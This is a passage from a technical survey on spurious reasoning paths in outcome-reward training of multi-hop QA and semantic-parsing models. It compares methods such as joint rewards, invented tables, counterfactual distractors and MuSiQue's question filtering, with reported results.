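*Beyond Outcome Rewards* by Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), which shares its main title with Huang's paper, uses short pieces of evidence for each question. A copy of the agent receives this evidence and estimates the probability of each step in a failed attempt. The method reduces the penalty for steps to which the copy assigns a higher probability than the agent did, and increases it for steps with a lower one. After 100 training steps, it matched or beat GRPO after 200. The researchers don't adjust successful attempts because they want to keep a variety of solutions, but this also preserves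 any spurious ones.

### Gains from better outcome training

Changes that add no information about individual steps can also bring large gains. In the CalibAdv experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary GRPO reached an average F1 of 49.2 before its training collapsed, and CalibAdv reached 56.7. LLD, which stops training from making successful responses less likely, reached 54.7, while four existing methods that use step signals scored between 47.8 and 52.5.

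Wu, Xie and colleagues also tried halving the penalty on every intermediate step in failed attempts, good or bad. F1 was 55.1, only 1.6 points below the version that estimated which steps were good. Much of the improvement therefore came from milder penalties and more stable training rather than from identifying the good steps.

The choice of answer score matters too. Jayadas and colleagues compared exact match with F1, which gives partial credit and so produces fewer ties. After the same amount of training, average exact match was 27.1% for the agents trained on exact match and 30.5% for those trained on F1. The exact-match agents failed to finish 22.8% of their attempts at multi-hop questions, compared with 12.7% for the F1 agents. Among finished attempts with two searches, the exact-match agents were slightly more accurate, so their lower overall score came mostly from failing to finish.

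An F1 reward can also lead agents to stop answering, as *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports, because a missing answer earned the same zero as a wrong one. Small penalties for failing to search or answer fixed this, and the agents then did better than those trained on exact match. The penalties apply to actions but require no labels for the reasoning path. Jin, Yoon and colleagues likewise raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average exact match from 30.3% to 38.9% by adding a reward for the correct format.

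These gains are as large as many of those from step rewards, so a step reward can look effective only because its baseline was poorly tuned. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by using F1 as the answer reward and the same training settings throughout, but they don't test whether their baseline would perform as well as their method if its training were more stable.

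## Changing the data so that a spurious path gives the wrong answer

An outcome reward can't distinguish two paths that always reach the same answer, but changing the facts can make their answers differ. Suppose the training set includes the film question twice, the second time with a copy of the graph in which the actors' other films are westerns and the directors' other films are comedies. The path through the directors now leads to "comedy" when the right answer is "western", so it gets no reward. This method doesn't require labels for the actors, but someone has to supply the second set of facts and the right answer for it.

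Much of this work comes from semantic parsing, the task of translating sentences into programs, because a computer can easily run one program on many sets of facts.

### One sentence, four pictures

CNLVR is a dataset of sentences about pictures, such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall". A system translates each sentence into a program and runs it on a description of the picture to decide whether the sentence is true. Because there are only two possible answers, a program unrelated to the sentence is right about half the time.

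But each sentence comes with four pictures. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) point out that such a program, which has a one-half chance of being right about each picture, is right about all four only (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 of the time, so they reward a program only if it gets all four right. This works less well against a program that is usually right, since one that succeeds on 90% of pictures passes four independent ones 66% of the time.

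The reward has to depend on all four answers together. In the earlier gradient example, a spurious path that was right half the time initially had the same gradient as the right path, 0.075. If a path instead earns a reward only when all four answers are right, and the spurious path gets at least one wrong, the expected reward J is 0.1, and the gradients are 0.09 for the right path and −0.03 for the spurious one.

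Goldman et al. tested this by training another version with a separate reward for each picture. Its consistency, the share of development sentences for which it was right about all four pictures, was 11.2%, compared with 67.4% for the version with the joint reward.

A joint reward is also harder to get, and a model trained from scratch reached a consistency of only 7.1%. To get training started, Goldman and colleagues wrote programs for 106 sentence templates and filled in different colours, shapes and numbers to make 6,158 labelled examples. They also stored programs that had worked on similar sentences. A model trained only on the labelled examples reached a consistency of 52.4%. The best system therefore needed the pictures to rule out spurious programs and some full program labels to find successful ones.

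### Invented tables

Most datasets have only one set of facts per question. Pasupat and Liang (2016) create additional sets for WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables, in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*. One question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The table below gives the venue, position and time for each year, first from the real table and then from an invented one.

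| Year | Real table | Invented table |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Hungary, 2nd, 47.12 | Finland, 7th, 46.62 |
| 2003 | Finland, 1st, 46.69 | Germany, 1st, 180.32 |
| 2005 | Germany, 11th, 46.62 | China, 1st, 47.12 |
| 2007 | Thailand, 1st, 182.05 | Hungary, 7th, 182.05 |
| 2008 | China, 7th, 180.32 | no row |

The right program picks the last first-place finish, while a spurious one picks the first-place finish with the longest time. Both return Thailand for the real table, but for the invented table the right program returns China and the spurious one returns Germany.

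An average question has about 25,000 programs that return the right answer. Pasupat and Liang make 30 invented tables per question by redrawing the cells in each column, then group the programs that agree on all 30. This gives 1,237 groups on average. Asking people for 30 new answers would cost too much, so they choose the five tables that minimize

(1/|Q|) Σ |F_t| log |F_t|,

where |Q| is the number of groups and F_t is the set of groups that give the same five answers, t. If every group gives a different set of answers, the sum is zero, and five answers from a person are enough to identify the right group.

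With error-free answers, the five tables ruled out 98.3% of spurious programs. Answers from crowd workers were less reliable. In a test on 177 questions, they eliminated every program for 11.3% of the questions. For another 9%, they eliminated the right programs but left some wrong ones. For the remaining questions, they ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs. Some invented tables made no sense, for example because a person died before being born. Allowing a program to disagree with the workers on one table cut the share of questions that lost every program from 11.3% to 3%, but the answers then ruled out only 78% of spurious programs.

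If about 3,000 of the 25,000 programs are correct, as the paper's averages suggest, removing 92.1% of the spurious ones still leaves roughly 1,700. Pasupat and Liang also didn't train a system on the remaining programs, so their result doesn't measure the filter's effect on learning.

### Checks that need no new answers

Related questions can also provide a check. "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" share a phrase, so the parts of their programs that represent it should match. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, add a reward for this overlap, measured by F1. They list 11 sets of equivalent phrases by hand and use them to make 1,579 pairs of CNLVR sentences.

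Consistency on the hidden test set rose from 64.3% for an earlier system to 74.0%. Much of this gain came from redesigning the programming language so that a phrase could have the same translation in every sentence. On the public test set, the redesign raised consistency from 61.3% to 69.6%, and the new reward raised it to 71.0%. The reward can't detect a mistake that both programs share. If a model translates "actors in" as "directors of" in two film questions, the programs still match.

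In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) replace the crowd workers by comparing the programs' results. For each sentence, they run every successful program on about 80 other pictures, find the most common result for each picture, and discard programs that match it on fewer than 80% of the pictures. This works if the right programs give the same results as one another while the spurious ones fail in different ways.

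Filtering raised average test consistency from 74.0% to 75.2%. On WikiTableQuestions, where the method adapts programs to run on other tables, test accuracy rose from 44.5% to 44.8%, but development accuracy fell from 43.7% to 43.2%. In a hand-checked sample of 30 CNLVR sentences, nearly every program that filtering discarded was spurious, but it kept 60% of the spurious programs. Requiring a program to match every vote removed 82% of spurious programs but lowered consistency, perhaps because it discarded too many good programs early in training.

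The vote can also choose the wrong meaning. For "There are 2 black blocks", it gave a perfect score both to a program that checks for at least two black blocks and to one that only checks that some object exists. A program that checks for exactly two scored 0.62. Lee, Kim and Jung count this as a failure, whereas Goldman and colleagues read such sentences as "at least 2". New answers from people would settle which reading is correct for the dataset.

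### Documents that contradict the shortcut

Changing facts in text is harder because no program can determine what the edited paragraph implies. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) therefore keep the original facts and add false leads. One HotpotQA question asks what the father of Kasper Schmeichel was voted to be by the IFFHS, a football organization, in 1992. The answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", and a model can find it by matching "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions.

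Their method copies the paragraph that contains the answer, changes the answer to something similar, such as "World's Best Defender", and replaces the father's name with an unrelated title. A model that only matches words now finds two possible answers, and it needs the first hop to tell which is right. A model could learn to ignore paragraphs whose titles appear nowhere else, so the method also adds a real paragraph that mentions each new title.

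The table shows exact match scores on HotpotQA. The one-hop model is a standard network that processes all the text together. The two-hop model focuses on different words of the question at each hop and also trains on a label for the intermediate entity.

| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, test with false leads | Training and test with false leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
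| One-hop with supporting-fact labels | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two-hop | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-hop with supporting-fact labels | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

In this experiment, labels alone raised the one-hop model's score on the test with false leads by 7 points, changed training data alone raised it by 11, and both together raised it by 18. Each seems to add something the other doesn't. For the two-hop model, supporting-fact labels helped only when the training data included false leads.

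The two-hop model's advantage also depended on the label for the intermediate entity. Without that label, it scored 37.4 after training with false leads, about the same as the one-hop model.

### Choosing questions that need the first answer

With MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues instead tried to exclude questions with shortcuts before any model was trained on them. They reasoned that a model that gets each hop right with probability p can answer a k-hop question by following every hop with probability at most pᵏ. If it can answer the last hop without the earlier results with probability r, this shortcut succeeds with probability r regardless of the number of hops. In a good question, r is therefore below pᵏ. For p = 0.9 and four hops, following the chain succeeds at most 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time would earn more reward.

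They build a two-hop question as follows:

1. Find two single-hop questions from different paragraphs, where the answer to the first is an entity named in the second.
2. Hide that entity in the second question and ask a trained model to answer it from ten paragraphs. Reject the pair if the model does too well.
3. Ask a model the first question without any text, and reject the pair if the model can answer it from memory or by guessing.
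4. Join the remaining pairs into questions of two to four hops, and have crowd workers write each one in natural English.

The second step kept only 26.5% of the second questions. The filter made the questions much harder for a one-paragraph model. A stronger model can reach only 37.8 F1 on MuSiQue by disconnected reasoning, compared with 68.8 on HotpotQA and 63.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

A second version of the dataset comes closer to testing the same question under changed facts. Each question appears twice, once with a text that supports the answer and once with a text that lacks the answer to one hop. A system gets credit only if it correctly judges which version is answerable. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's answer F1 fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best multi-hop model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. As with the four pictures, scoring related cases together makes a shortcut much less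 useful.

### Subtracting what one paragraph can explain

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, try to separate disconnected reasoning from multi-hop reasoning during training. Their method splits the text into one paragraph, s, and all the others, c. It trains the sum

F(q, s, c\*) + F(q, s\*, c) + F(q, s, c) − C

to predict the answer and the supporting facts. F is the model's score for question q, and C is a learned constant. In the first term, c\* consists of paragraphs from other questions. In the second, s\* is a copy of s with some words replaced at random. These two terms should account for whatever either part of the text can explain alone, so that the third has to learn what requires both. At test time, the method uses only F(q, s, c) − C.

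The table shows answer F1 on HotpotQA and how much of it disconnected reasoning could account for. Each cell gives the score without the method, then with it.

| Model | Answer F1 | Disconnected reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2, 74.0 | 47.5, 45.5 |
| XLNet | 76.2, 75.9 | 50.3, 49.8 |
| DFGN | 71.7, 73.3 | 44.5, 48.3 |
| HGN | 73.3, 70.9 | 47.0, 41.1 |

The effect on answers was small and inconsistent. Disconnected reasoning fell by 2 points for BERT and 6 for HGN, but rose by almost 4 for DFGN. The method worked better for choosing supporting sentences, where BERT's disconnected score fell from 64.1 to 54.6. The effect on answers may be weak partly because the same network computes all three terms, so a shortcut it learns in the first two is still available in the third.

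### Fictional facts in recent training

Invented facts can also keep a language model from answering from memory. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on fictional questions generated from templates improved results on real multi-hop benchmarks. The training and test questions had no facts in common, so the models can't have improved by memorizing answers. This is good evidence that skill at combining facts can transfer, but it doesn't show which spurious paths the models stopped using.

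Other training methods combine changed data with information about the steps. *LongTraceRL* (2026) builds questions from chains of linked Wikipedia pages, disguises names and dates so that matching keywords won't work, and takes its distractors from AI agents' searches. It rewards the reasoning process as well as the answer. *DeFacto* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about images. It includes altered cases in which the right response is "Unknown" and penalizes unsupported guesses. In the unaltered cases, it also rewards the model for selecting the relevant parts of the image.

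### Compared with labels on the steps

New answers don't always take less work to collect than labels. The expert in the study by Yih and colleagues took about four times as long to find an answer in Freebase as to build a query. Reading a small table should be much faster than searching Freebase, and it doesn't require an expert. Writing about 25,000 questions for MuSiQue cost roughly $11,000, but those questions also came with labelled steps. A program that has the right path can produce new answers with almost no extra work, but that path can also be used as the label.

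For text, building the changed data also often requires knowing the reasoning steps, even when training uses only final answers. Jiang and Bansal have to know which paragraphs support the answer, and Guo and colleagues train on supporting-fact labels. The benchmark *CRiT-QA* (2026) keeps MuSiQue's questions and uses MuSiQue's sub-questions to replace each answer along the chain with a fictional one. Tao and colleagues also rebuild questions from MuSiQue. By contrast, Pasupat and Liang need only a way to generate and run programs.

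A model can keep using a spurious path if the path gives the right answer in every version of the facts. For example, a model can answer a question about the year George III died by finding the end of his reign. Replacing him with a fictional king who also dies on the throne stops the model from using memory, but "end of reign" still gives the right year. Exposing that path requires a king who abdicates. Whoever changes the data must anticipate this mistake or vary the facts widely enough to include such a case. A label on the relation "year of death" excludes the path even if nobody anticipated it, but a label on the supporting passage does not.

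Retrained models can also learn new shortcuts, as Min and colleagues' one-paragraph model did when it recovered most of its lost score. When Guo and colleagues used only one of their two altered inputs, BERT's disconnected-reasoning score for answers rose from 47.5 to 50.2 or 48.8, depending on which one they used. They suggest that a model can still use one shortcut when the other is blocked. Trivedi and colleagues reapplied their filter using models trained on the finished MuSiQue, and 21% of the second questions still failed it.

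The choice of distractors can also create a shortcut. When the distractors in MuSiQue came from all of Wikipedia, a model that was not given the question identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4. When they came from paragraphs that support other questions, its F1 was zero.
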